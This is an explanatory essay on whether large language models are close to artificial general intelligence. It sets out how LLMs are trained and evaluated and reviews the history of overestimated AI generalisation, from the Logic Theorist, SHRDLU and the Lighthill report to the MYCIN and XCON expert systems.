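# Are large language models close to artificial general intelligence? The evidence, and the record of overestimating how computer abilities generalise

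## What is being asked, and how the systems work

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with roughly the breadth of human cognitive ability, unlike a program that can only play chess or only read X-rays. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Its developers then usually train it further to follow instructions and solve tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. The same LLM can draft a letter, translate it, write a computer program and explain a point of contract law, and this range has led some researchers and company heads to say that AGI is near or already here. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said in September 2026 that AGI may have arrived or become imminent with its newest model, according to Musser's *Scientific American* article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Other researchers disagree, and earlier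 forecasts of this kind mostly failed.

### Three separate questions

People who argue about whether LLMs are close to AGI are often answering different questions. One is whether today's models meet a stated standard of general intelligence. Another is how soon any system will meet one. The third is whether doing well at one task predicts doing well at another. This is a question about generalisation, which means success on tasks that differ from those a system was built for, trained on or tested on.

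A model can meet one standard for AGI, and a system that meets a harder one can be close, even if the model's abilities don't generalise from one to the other. Suppose a model passes the written licensing exams of every major profession, including law, but can't do a year of a junior lawyer's actual work, with missing documents and clients who change their minds. It meets the standard if the standard is passing those exams, but not if it is doing the work. Its developer might still have a system that can do the work in eighteen months, because the developer has begun training on records of office work. The exam result would be no guide to this, since the later ability would come from new training aimed at that work. Conversely, a small network that has learned a correct method for multiplying numbers of any length generalises perfectly within multiplication, but it meets nobody's standard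 for AGI and is no evidence of when another system will.

Musser notes that AGI arrived years ago by some definitions and has yet to arrive by others. Musser also separates the breadth of a system's abilities from their level. The first LLMs were general even though they were barely articulate, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman in one narrow area. A higher score in one field is therefore evidence about level, but whether it is also evidence about breadth depends on how well ability in that field generalises to others.

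### How developers make and run an LLM

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes the usual pipeline. Developers first gather web pages, books and program code, often trillions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They strip out menus and boilerplate, and remove duplicate documents so that the model does not simply memorise repeated passages.

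Pretraining comes next. The model is a mathematical function with anywhere from millions to over a trillion adjustable numbers, its parameters. It takes in a stretch of text and puts out a probability for every token that could follow. Training adjusts the parameters so as to raise the quantity

$$L(\mathcal{U}) = \sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k},\dots,u_{i-1};\Theta)$$

where $u_i$ is the token at position $i$, $k$ is the number of preceding tokens the model takes into account, and $\Theta$ stands for the parameters. Say the text runs "The boy ate the apple". If the model gives "apple" a probability of 0.5 after the first four words, that token contributes about −0.7 to the sum (using natural logarithms); at a probability of 0.01 it contributes about −4.6. Nobody has to label anything, because the text itself supplies the right answer at each step.

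Musser reports an argument by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, that predicting the next token well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. If a text contains a worked sum, for example, a model can predict the last line by doing the sum, or by reproducing the answer from a copy of the same sum in its training text. The training objective rewards both equally, and much of the dispute about LLMs stems from this.

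Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, as a web page might. Developers therefore train it further to predict the next token in examples of instructions followed by good answers. They then usually train it to give answers that people prefer, for instance by training a second model to predict how people would rate answers and rewarding the LLM for answers that model rates highly.

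A later stage of training produces a reasoning model, an LLM that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe this stage as training on selected examples of step-by-step work, together with reinforcement learning on rewards that a machine can verify. In the reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a mathematics problem or a piece of code, and a checker compares the final answer with the known one or runs the code against tests. Training then makes the kinds of steps that led to correct answers more probable, without anyone having to write those steps out beforehand. When the model is in use, an operator can also adjust how many intermediate tokens it produces before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, attributes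 a growing share of recent improvement to later training and to extra computing at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data.

Reinforcement learning of this kind works best where answers are easy to check, mostly in mathematics and programming. A model may practise on an enormous number of such problems. A rising mathematics score does not show whether the skill generalises to work that no program can grade, such as advising a client.

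An LLM on its own only produces text. To make an agent, which can act, observe the result and continue, developers run the LLM in a loop with tools. The software around the LLM is called the harness, and van Duijn and colleagues describe an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a harness. The harness puts the task and the available tools in the prompt. When the model outputs a command, such as one to run a program, the harness runs it, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, until the task is finished or the budget runs out. The harness can also give the model a memory by storing notes in files and retrieving them when they become relevant. Without a harness, the model has only its parameters, which change only through further training, and the limited text it can take in at once.

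An agent's test score measures the model and harness together. An ability the bare model lacks may appear once the harness adds a calculator or a checking step, so two scores for "the same model" in different harnesses may not be comparable.

### What a test score covers

A model's training distribution is the range of material it learned from and how often each kind appears. English web text is plentiful in it, Dutch is much scarcer, and a board game invented next week is absent. Researchers call a task that lies far from this material out of distribution. This idea was easy to apply to older systems with a single purpose, because a program trained to sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable would be used to sort more film reviews. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) point out in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* that an LLM has no such fixed set of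 uses, and that many of the things people want from it, such as answering a firm's emails, have no ready-made test. Companies also seldom publish everything that went into a commercial model, so outsiders often cannot tell how far a task is from the training material.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare systems. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, gives the example of continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. The answer 21 has an error of 0, any other answer has an error of 1, and the test score is the average error over many such items. These are the Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. They are so common on the web that a model could answer 21 either by applying the addition rule or because 21 nearly always comes next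 in print. The sequence 4, 9, 13, 22, 35, 57 follows the same rule but is far less common, so the answer 92 would be better evidence that the model is using the rule.

Researchers call it contamination when test problems or their answers are in a model's training data. Contamination inflates scores, and it is hard to rule out when the training data are secret. Testing with new problems or altered versions of old ones helps.

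Even a perfectly clean benchmark supports only a modest conclusion. If a model gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions, one can expect it to get about 95% on another random sample from the same pool. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, stress that this guarantee doesn't cover tasks outside the pool, which are usually the ones people care about. Inferring an ability such as "mathematical reasoning" from the score requires a further argument that the test measures what it is meant to measure, a property psychologists call construct validity. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, criticises the field for often skipping this argument and reporting benchmark results as though they were general abilities.

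### From one performance to general competence

A person who correctly works out that 347 × 586 is 203,342 can almost certainly multiply four-digit numbers too, given more paper and some patience. This inference is so familiar that people rarely spell it out. It rests on how the person got the answer. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, and nobody learns all their products by heart, so a person who gets a handful right has used the school procedure: multiply by each digit in turn, shift, carry and add. The same procedure works for numbers of any length.

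A computer can easily store all 810,000 products of two three-digit numbers. A program that only looked them up would score 100% on any test of three-digit multiplication and fail every four-digit problem. Millière and Rathkopf use a similar table, of memorised additions, as their example of performance without competence. Performance is how well behaviour meets a standard on a task, and competence is the underlying capacity to meet that standard under good conditions. Few people think an LLM is literally a table. The harder cases lie between a table and general competence, such as a patchwork of rules that gets the last digit and rough size of a product right but is exact only for problems like those in the training text.

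Mancoridis and colleagues formalise the human inference. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be all the strings that bear on a concept, and let an interpretation $f$ sort them into valid uses (1) and invalid ones (0). One interpretation, $f^*$, is correct. People can misunderstand the concept only in certain ways, so their possible interpretations form a limited set $\mathcal{F}_h$. Somebody who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and one or two questions are enough to reveal the mistake. A good exam therefore contains a small set of questions $S$, a "keystone", such that anyone whose interpretation is in $\mathcal{F}_h$ and who answers all of $S$ correctly must hold $f^*$.

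For an LLM with its own set of possible interpretations $\mathcal{F}_l$, the exam is valid if $\mathcal{F}_l = \mathcal{F}_h$. It is also enough that every way an LLM can go wrong is a way a person can. The multiplication table breaks the condition, since no person misunderstands multiplication by getting every three-digit product right and failing at longer ones. The paper calls passing the keystone without the correct interpretation "potemkin understanding", after the villages that were supposedly all façade. The framework shows that an excellent exam for people can be a poor one for machines even when nothing is wrong with the questions, but it does not settle how often this happens.

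People also infer from someone's ability at one task how well they will do at a quite different one, relying on correlations between human abilities. Freiesleben draws on a standard theory in psychology in which abilities such as reasoning, working memory and processing speed correlate, so psychologists can model them with a common factor, often interpreted as general intelligence. Someone who reasons well, for example, probably has a decent memory too. The same correlations may not hold in a system with a very different make-up. LLM abilities may cluster in some other pattern, and finding out requires measuring them across many tasks.

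Wrong inferences of this sort can lead to worse results from a strictly better model. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. The weaker one can do nothing else, while the stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, a combination no person has. A user who tries the weaker model may see its limits and use it only for arithmetic, where it never errs. The same user, impressed by the stronger model, assumes it can also do single-variable calculus, which would be a sensible guess about a colleague, and gives it all three kinds of question. If the kinds are equally common, a third of its answers are wrong.

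The roboticist Rodney Brooks has long warned against this guess. *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015) gives the example of software that correctly labels a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. A person who can do that also knows how a baby's body fits together and exactly where the baby is in the picture. The software of the time had neither ability, and Brooks thought it useless for telling a robot where to reach to pick the baby up.

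The opposite error is to dismiss an ability that does generalise, for example only because the system doesn't work the way a human does. Millière and Rathkopf call this mistake mechanistic chauvinism. A network that adds by a strange method is competent at addition if the method works for all numbers, even if it is nothing like carrying the one. Brooks, in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, denies that LLMs reason at all, partly because they are "not doing what humans are doing when we say they are reasoning". That may be true, but a difference in method doesn't by itself show that they don't reason. Brooks also claims that the word "reasoning" leads people to predict badly, which can be tested.

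It is also a mistake to treat every failure as a lack of competence. A model can fail because of the prompt's wording or the required answer format, just as a nervous student can fail an exam on material she knows. To test whether a model is sensitive to English grammar, for example, a tester can ask it which of "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" is better English, or compare the probabilities it gives to the two sentences. Only the explicit question requires a judgement about grammar, which is a separate skill, so a model might answer it wrongly but still give the correct sentence a higher probability. A reasoning model may also fail a problem with a small allowance of intermediate tokens and solve it with a larger one. But somebody can always invent an excuse for a failure, so such explanations need independent support, such as a rerun in which the supposed obstacle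 is removed and the model succeeds.

Researchers therefore have to test whether a model is using the table or the procedure. The obvious method is to change the task and see whether performance survives. Researchers can also look inside the model. Van Duijn and colleagues describe two ways of doing so. One is to train a small classifier to read information off the network's internal activity. The other is to alter that activity and see whether the answer changes accordingly. They rate the second as the strongest evidence, because information can be present in a network without affecting its output. But it requires access to the parameters, so most work of this kind concerns small models and narrow tasks. Outsiders studying the largest commercial models mostly have to rely on changing the task.

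## From 1957 to 1976: early programs and the first failed forecasts

Researchers wrote every step of the first AI programs by hand, so they knew exactly how the programs worked. They still misjudged how far the methods would generalise.

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon built the Logic Theorist in the mid-1950s to find proofs in elementary logic. It worked backwards from the statement it had to prove, looking for axioms or earlier theorems that would imply it. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (Chauvet, 2018) recounts that the program soon proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. Its makers thought one of the proofs was more elegant than the one in the book.

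Their next program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), was an attempt to separate the method of solving problems from any particular subject. It used means-ends analysis, in which the program compares the present state with the goal, picks a difference, and looks up an operation that reduces differences of that kind. If the operation can't yet apply, the program makes removing the obstacle a new, smaller goal and repeats the procedure. For example, to turn "R and (if not P then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R", the program first swaps the two halves, which are in the wrong order. It then applies a rule of logic to rewrite "if not P then Q" as "P or Q", because the goal has "or" in place of "if ... then". Finally, it swaps P and Q. The procedure would be the same for a puzzle or a trigonometry problem, but for every new subject a person had to supply the list of operations and the differences each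 one reduces.

### The forecasts

Simon said in a 1957 talk, which he and Newell published the next year, that there were already machines "that think, that learn, and that create". He forecast that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. By 1967 no program was close to winning the chess title, and none had proved an important new theorem.

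Simon's best-known forecast is that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually date it to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book, but Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced it to 1960. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services, so he wasn't predicting that machines would take over every job. He did predict that they would be technically capable of any human work, and they weren't by 1980, twenty years after the original forecast, or by 1985, twenty years after the reprint.

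Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". In 1970, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him in *Life* magazine as expecting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, wrote a rebuttal at the time, and later called the quotation made up. Muehlhauser gives good reasons to distrust the article. Darrach misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also claimed that Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth, when it could barely travel down a straight corridor. The quotation is poor evidence of what Minsky believed, but his 1967 forecast is undisputed and was itself optimistic.

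The field was more divided than these quotations suggest. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected computers to reach adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% expected it to take more than 50 years.

### SHRDLU and the world of blocks

The most impressive program of the period was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd finished around 1970 as a doctoral student at MIT. It held typed conversations in English about a simulated table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box, and a simulated arm could move these objects.

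SHRDLU used its model of the table while it was still parsing a sentence. The command "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" could mean that the pyramid now on the block should go into the box, or that the pyramid should go onto the block that is in the box. After the parser grouped the words "the blue pyramid on the block", the program could check whether any blue pyramid was standing on a block. If none was, it dropped that grouping and tried the other. Winograd had also written small procedures for the meanings of words, so "a red cube" became a search through the list of objects for a red block with equal sides.

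The program treated each command as a goal and broke it into smaller goals. To put a red block on a green one, the arm had to be holding the red block, and the green one needed room on top. Before the arm could pick up the red block, it had to clear anything off it, which might mean finding a free spot on the table for a pyramid. Each requirement called another procedure, and if one choice failed, the program went back and tried the next. It kept a record of its goals, so when a user asked why it had moved the pyramid, it could answer that it had done so to clear the red block. It could also work out what "it" referred to, ask about an ambiguous command, and answer questions about earlier states of the table. Users could teach it new words, and it could build a "steeple" after being told that the word meant a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid.

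A person who could do all this in English could also talk about a kitchen, but Winograd's program could not, and more running time would not have helped. Its list of objects was complete and certain, so a failed search for a blue pyramid on a block proved that there was none. A program with an incomplete list of the objects in a kitchen can't draw that conclusion. The words in Winograd's program also had very few meanings. It used "on" to mean physical support, but people are also on the phone, on strike and on time, and somebody would have had to write a procedure for each further use and make it work alongside all the others.

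Computing power was another obstacle. In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill noted that a large computer with very sophisticated programming was "just sufficient to make slow conversation possible" about the blocks. The experimental psychologist Stuart Sutherland, who wrote one of the report's four commentaries, was more hopeful. He pointed out that Winograd had drawn on ten years of other people's work. He added that newer programming languages already let a program take account of why a procedure had failed, while SHRDLU's language could do little more than try another procedure. The newer languages made such programs easier to write, but people still had to supply the knowledge.

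### Combinatorial explosion

Lighthill's main technical explanation for the field's disappointments was combinatorial explosion. A program with 10 choices at each of 5 steps faces $10^5$, or 100,000, possible sequences, and with 20 steps it faces $10^{20}$. A computer that checks a million sequences a second would take a tenth of a second to check the first set and about three million years to check the second. Better hardware hardly helps, because a machine a thousand times faster can look only three steps further in the same time.

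The same thing happens when a program has to combine facts. Twenty facts can form 1,140 groups of three, and 1,000 facts can form more than 166 million. A method that tries combinations until one works may therefore do well with a few facts about blocks on a table but be useless with a body of knowledge fifty times as large.

The remedy was heuristics, rules of thumb for deciding which options a program can ignore. If a heuristic cuts the 10 choices at each step to 2, a 20-step problem has about a million sequences, which the computer can check in a second. But a good heuristic usually depends on knowledge of the subject, as Lighthill stressed. He wrote that chess programs had reached the standard of an experienced club player mainly because people had put their understanding of chess into the formula that scored positions. DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of molecules from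 mass-spectrometer readings, worked well because its makers had studied that one problem in great detail. By his account, general methods ran into the combinatorial explosion, while the methods that avoided it relied on human knowledge of one subject and did not carry over to others.

### The Lighthill report and the replies

Britain's Science Research Council, which paid for most university research in the field, had asked Lighthill for an outsider's view. He spent about two months on the report (39 full working days, according to Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*) and delivered it in July 1972. He sorted the work into advanced automation, computer studies of the brain and nervous system, and a category in between that he called "building robots", which included general problem solving, language programs and chess. He thought the first two had produced respectable if disappointing results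 and would be absorbed into engineering and biology. The goal of the third was a general-purpose program, which seemed to him "as remote as ever". Some scientists had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s. He contrasted this with the view, common among people who had studied the work, that no such system would arrive in the twentieth century, and none did. He also remarked that handwriting recognition seemed "completely out of reach", but banks had machines reading handwritten cheques in the 1990s.

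Sutherland answered that the middle category was basic research into how intelligence can work, whether or not it had uses. He said researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years, and that the purpose of their work was to find out how to express and combine heuristics. He conceded that no solution was in sight for getting a program to create its own. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, largely sided with Lighthill. Donald Michie, who had founded the AI group at Edinburgh, complained that Lighthill had not consulted the leading American researchers. He compared experimental robots to wind tunnels, which engineers build to test theories of flight.

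The sharpest reply came from John McCarthy of Stanford, whose *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (1974) also conceded the most. He agreed with Sutherland that the combinatorial explosion was already well known, and thought Lighthill had missed the main difficulty, representing knowledge of the world in a program. Lighthill had praised an automatic landing system that used ordinary control engineering. McCarthy pointed out that it relied on radio beams and a clear runway, and that landing on an unmarked dirt strip with cows on it would need AI. But he also criticised his own field. He said too many papers had the "look ma, no hands" disease: they reported that a computer had done something new without explaining the mechanism. He added that the inventors of general schemes such as GPS had believed any problem would fit their scheme, and had published forecasts based on that belief.

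These replies defend AI well enough as a science, but they don't show that anyone could have developed a general program from those of 1973, and Sutherland and McCarthy did not claim to know how. But Lighthill's argument had a gap too. He assumed that people would have to enter knowledge by hand, because machine learning had worked only for tiny vocabularies. An LLM gets most of its knowledge from text, without anyone writing it out as rules.

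In mid-1973 the BBC filmed a debate at the Royal Institution in London between Lighthill, who argued that the general-purpose robot was a mirage, and Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory. McCarthy's notes, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), open by defining AI as the study of intellectual mechanisms apart from their applications and how people or animals realise them. He wrote that Lighthill's report did not recognise this definition "even as a proposition to be refuted", so the two sides were to some extent judging different projects.

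### The first AI winter

According to a standard history quoted by Muehlhauser, the British government ended support for AI research at all but two universities, and large-scale support returned only in the early 1980s. It is less clear how much of this Lighthill caused. The research council was already worried that AI was not delivering what researchers had promised, and Michie's department at Edinburgh was in open conflict, as the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) recounts. Agar found in the archives that the council had steered the supposedly independent report before Lighthill wrote it.

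In the United States the cuts came at different times and for different reasons. The government stopped paying for machine translation after a critical report in 1966. A 1969 law pushed the military research agency ARPA, the field's main funder, towards projects with a military use, and by 1974 it had cut back on general AI research. Researchers later called this period the first AI winter, a term they coined in 1984 when they feared another downturn. Some historians doubt that it was a winter for the whole field. Thomas Haigh points out that SIGART, the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to about 3,500 in 1978. The early 1970s were still bad for the large laboratories, for British researchers and for anyone forecasting general intelligence within a decade or two.

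### What the critics said had gone wrong

The earliest diagnosis came from machine translation. In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer translating 49 selected Russian sentences with a vocabulary of 250 words, and newspapers announced a bilingual machine. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, one of the first full-time researchers in the field, argued in 1960 that fully automatic translation of high quality was out of reach. His example came from a story about a boy who finds his toy box: "The box was in the pen." Here "pen" must mean a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. A program can't learn this from a grammar or a dictionary. It has to know the usual sizes of things, and other sentences require countless other facts. Bar-Hillel concluded that a translating machine would need something like a universal encyclopedia, which he thought hopeless.

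In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the argument more general. He described a pattern of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties" in translation, game playing, problem solving and pattern recognition. He explained the pattern by arguing that people use context, pick out what is essential, and respond to things at the edge of their attention, rather than searching through explicit options. He saw no reason to think that more rules and more search would produce the same abilities. Dreyfus later called the underlying mistake the first-step fallacy, an idea he credited to Bar-Hillel. It is the assumption that an early success lies on a continuous path to the full goal, so that any improvement counts as progress towards it. His brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey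 to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

Most AI researchers scorned Dreyfus's 1965 paper. Muehlhauser had expected to side with them, but he found its criticisms of 1960s methods largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. He also found it careless in places, where Dreyfus wrote that something was impossible for a digital computer but meant that it was impossible for one programmed in the style of the time.

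The AI researcher Drew McDermott complained in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976) that researchers named parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped the parts would have. A programmer who calls a procedure UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anybody could still be convinced that it understood anything. He thought the name "General Problem Solver" had caused a lot of needless excitement, and that "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" would have been better. He was equally critical of PLANNER, the language family that SHRDLU relied on, where programmers wrote GOAL for an operation that a later language called FETCH. His complaint explains how people who could read every line of a program's code still overrated the program, though it doesn't prove that any given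 program lacked an ability.

### When an early success lies on the path

A first-step fallacy is easier to identify after the effort has failed, because some first steps do lead to the goal. Chess is the clearest example from this period. Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no program could yet play a decent game, and in 1967 he lost to the program Mac Hack. He protested, fairly, that he had never said computers would always play badly. But Chauvet reports that he had made a stronger claim, placing chess and Go among the problems on which work would produce results only with a different type of computer. Programs on ordinary digital computers reached master strength in the early 1980s, and a digital machine beat the world champion in 1997.

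Chess programs succeeded largely by searching, despite the combinatorial explosion of possible positions. Alpha-beta pruning lets a program skip any line of play that cannot change its choice of move. Once it has found a reply that refutes a move, for example, it needn't examine the other replies. With $b$ moves available at each turn and a search $d$ turns deep, a full search looks at $b^d$ final positions. Pruning cuts this to roughly $2b^{d/2}$ when the program tries the best moves first. For 30 moves and 8 turns, 656 billion positions become about 1.6 million. The growth is still exponential, but faster computers could search deeper, and deeper searches reliably produced better play. Dreyfus was right that good human players don't work this way, but he wrongly concluded that a machine couldn't succeed by doing so.

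McCarthy made a similar mistake. He expected master-level play to need more than better tree search, including the ability to recognise the patterns that players call chess ideas, and he lost a £250 bet on progress in computer chess by 1978. According to a 1983 history that Muehlhauser quotes, early researchers believed that whoever understood great chess playing would have reached "the core of human intellectual behavior". But the machines that eventually mastered chess could do nothing else. The early programs were a step towards the championship, which came thirty years later than Simon had predicted, but winning it was not a step towards general intelligence.

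An observer in 1970 could have checked how much work it took to widen a program's range. To play better, a chess program needed more computing and some refinement, while the rules stayed the same. For SHRDLU to talk about more things, somebody had to write more procedures, and each new one could interfere with those already there. GPS needed a new table of operations for every subject. People were doing the generalising for both SHRDLU and GPS, and the programs' successes didn't show how much of that work remained.

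Even this check can mislead, because it measures a method only in its current form. In 1957 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt proposed the perceptron, a simple neural network that learned to sort images into classes. He expected such devices to eventually form concepts and translate languages. In 1969 Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert proved that a perceptron with one layer of adjustable connections cannot learn certain simple distinctions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Funding for such networks largely disappeared, and for decades Rosenblatt's forecast looked like a clear example of the first-step fallacy. LLMs are many-layered descendants of his device, and they translate well. This advance required a way to train many layers at once, along with far more data and computing power than anyone had in 1969.

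## From 1980 to 1993: expert systems and the second collapse

Lighthill had considered the chemistry program DENDRAL limited because it depended on knowledge of a single subject. Researchers at Stanford turned that dependence into a general method. They questioned specialists in a narrow subject, wrote down what the specialists knew as rules, and had a fairly simple program apply the rules. They called the result an expert system, and in the 1980s expert systems brought AI from the laboratory into business.

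### How an expert system works

An expert system has a collection of if-then rules and an inference engine, the program that applies them. The best-known early example is MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. Medical rules are rarely certain, so each one had a certainty factor. *Details of the Consultation System*, a technical description of MYCIN, defines this as a number from −1 to +1, where +1 means the conclusion is certainly true, −1 means it is certainly false, and 0 means there is no evidence either way.

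Here are three made-up rules, much simpler than the real ones, about *Pseudomonas*, a bacterium that often infects burns:

- Rule A: if the patient has a serious burn and the burn looks infected, then the burn is the source of the infection (0.8).
- Rule B: if the burn is the source of the infection and the organism is rod-shaped, then the organism is *Pseudomonas* (0.5).
- Rule C: if the patient's immune defences are weak, then the organism is *Pseudomonas* (0.4).

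MYCIN's engine worked backwards from a possible conclusion. To find out whether the organism is *Pseudomonas*, it looks for rules that end in that conclusion and finds B and C. Rule B depends on the source of the infection, which leads the engine to rule A. No rule concludes that a burn looks infected, so the program prompts the doctor for the answer. Suppose the doctor is certain about the burn and the weak defences (1.0 each), fairly sure that the burn looks infected (0.75), and nearly sure that the organism is rod-shaped (0.9).

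Lacher, in *Stanford Certainty factor Algebra*, sets out the arithmetic. When "and" joins several conditions, the engine takes the lowest of their factors, and it then multiplies this by the factor of the rule:

$$\text{A: } \min(1.0,\ 0.75)\times 0.8 = 0.6 \qquad \text{B: } \min(0.6,\ 0.9)\times 0.5 = 0.3 \qquad \text{C: } 1.0\times 0.4 = 0.4$$

Rules B and C support the same conclusion, so the engine combines them:

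$$0.3 + 0.4 - (0.3\times 0.4) = 0.58$$

Rule C moves the total 40% of the way from 0.3 to 1. MYCIN also ignored any premise with a factor of 0.2 or less, which saved doctors from answering many questions about unlikely possibilities.

The engine tried every rule that bore on a hypothesis, so specialists could add a rule without worrying about where it went in the list. This convenience required some rough arithmetic. The last formula correctly gives the probability that at least one of two independent events happens, but medical evidence is seldom independent. A serious burn weakens the immune system, so rules B and C partly count the same fact twice.

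### MYCIN against the specialists

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested MYCIN on meningitis, where doctors often have to choose drugs before the laboratory has identified the organism. A physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital. Five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student read a written summary of each case and prescribed treatment, with textbooks and no time limit. The researchers ran MYCIN on the same summaries and added the treatment each patient had received.

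Eight specialists from other institutions, who had all published on meningitis, then rated each prescription as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable. They didn't know who had written which prescription, or that one of the prescribers was a computer program.

| Prescriber | Favourable ratings, out of 80 | Cases in which most evaluators accepted the treatment, out of 10 | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
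|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated Stanford specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first by only two ratings out of 80, in a study of only ten cases. The study is good evidence that its advice was about as good as the Stanford specialists', but weak evidence that it was better. The evaluators also disagreed a good deal with one another, which is partly why no score was above 65%. The hospital's own doctors never missed an organism either, but they tended to prescribe several drugs at once. In six of the eight cases where they did so, one drug or none would have been enough.

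No hospital adopted MYCIN for routine use. Yu and colleagues had left open whether doctors would accept it, what it would cost and what the legal position would be. Another obstacle was that MYCIN had no connection to hospital records, so a doctor had to type in the case by answering its questions, which could take half an hour or more. Its makers concluded that good advice was not enough, and they paid much more attention to doctors' working habits when they designed a later program, ONCOCIN.

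### XCON and the cost of keeping it going

The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold VAX computers in so many variations that customers often ordered parts that didn't work together, or left out parts they needed. Technical editors checked every order by hand and had become a bottleneck. DEC had failed to automate the job with conventional programs, so it turned to John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University. His program, first called R1 and then XCON, corrected each order and drew diagrams showing where every part went.

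*R1* (McDermott, 1981) puts a typical system at about 90 components. Trying out arrangements of that many parts would have run into the combinatorial explosion, but XCON searched very little because its rules nearly always determined the next step. DEC used it regularly from January 1980. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98% accuracy, according to *Configuration with R1/XCon*, a short case summary that puts the savings at $25 million a year. Another common estimate is $40 million over six years, or about $7 million a year. These estimates are too far apart for both to be right, but XCON was clearly worth having on either one.

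XCON had about 750 rules when it reached DEC. Writing from inside the company, Polit reports in *R1 And Beyond* that the engineers who took over the program knew neither expert systems nor the language it used, and needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain it themselves. The program grew to 1,000 rules and then to 2,500 as it covered more machines. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC ended up training its maintainers with a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship.

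Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) report in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that after seven years XCON had 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. That is roughly 60 rules a week, and about four times as many a year as the original program contained. XCON still performed well, but it was getting harder to change, and DEC was developing a new language to rewrite it in. The company could extend the program to new computers only by paying people to write more rules, much as somebody had to write new procedures for SHRDLU.

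### From two successes to a boom

MYCIN's inference engine contained no medical knowledge, so its makers could remove the medical rules and distribute the rest as EMYCIN, a tool for building expert systems on other subjects. Wyatt credits MYCIN's makers with encouraging widespread experiments in universities and companies in the early 1980s and helping to create a thriving commercial sector. By 1985, companies around the world were spending over a billion dollars a year on AI, mostly on their own AI departments.

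The engine did generalise, in that it could apply rules about any subject, and it was tempting to think that only rules and computing power were missing. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a 1984 panel discussion at which B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University said that people looked at a few systems and extrapolated that "all it takes is more of the same", such as 30,000 rules or a faster machine. Roger Schank of Yale told the panel about a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park for expert-system companies and believed that these systems already contained everything a person knew.

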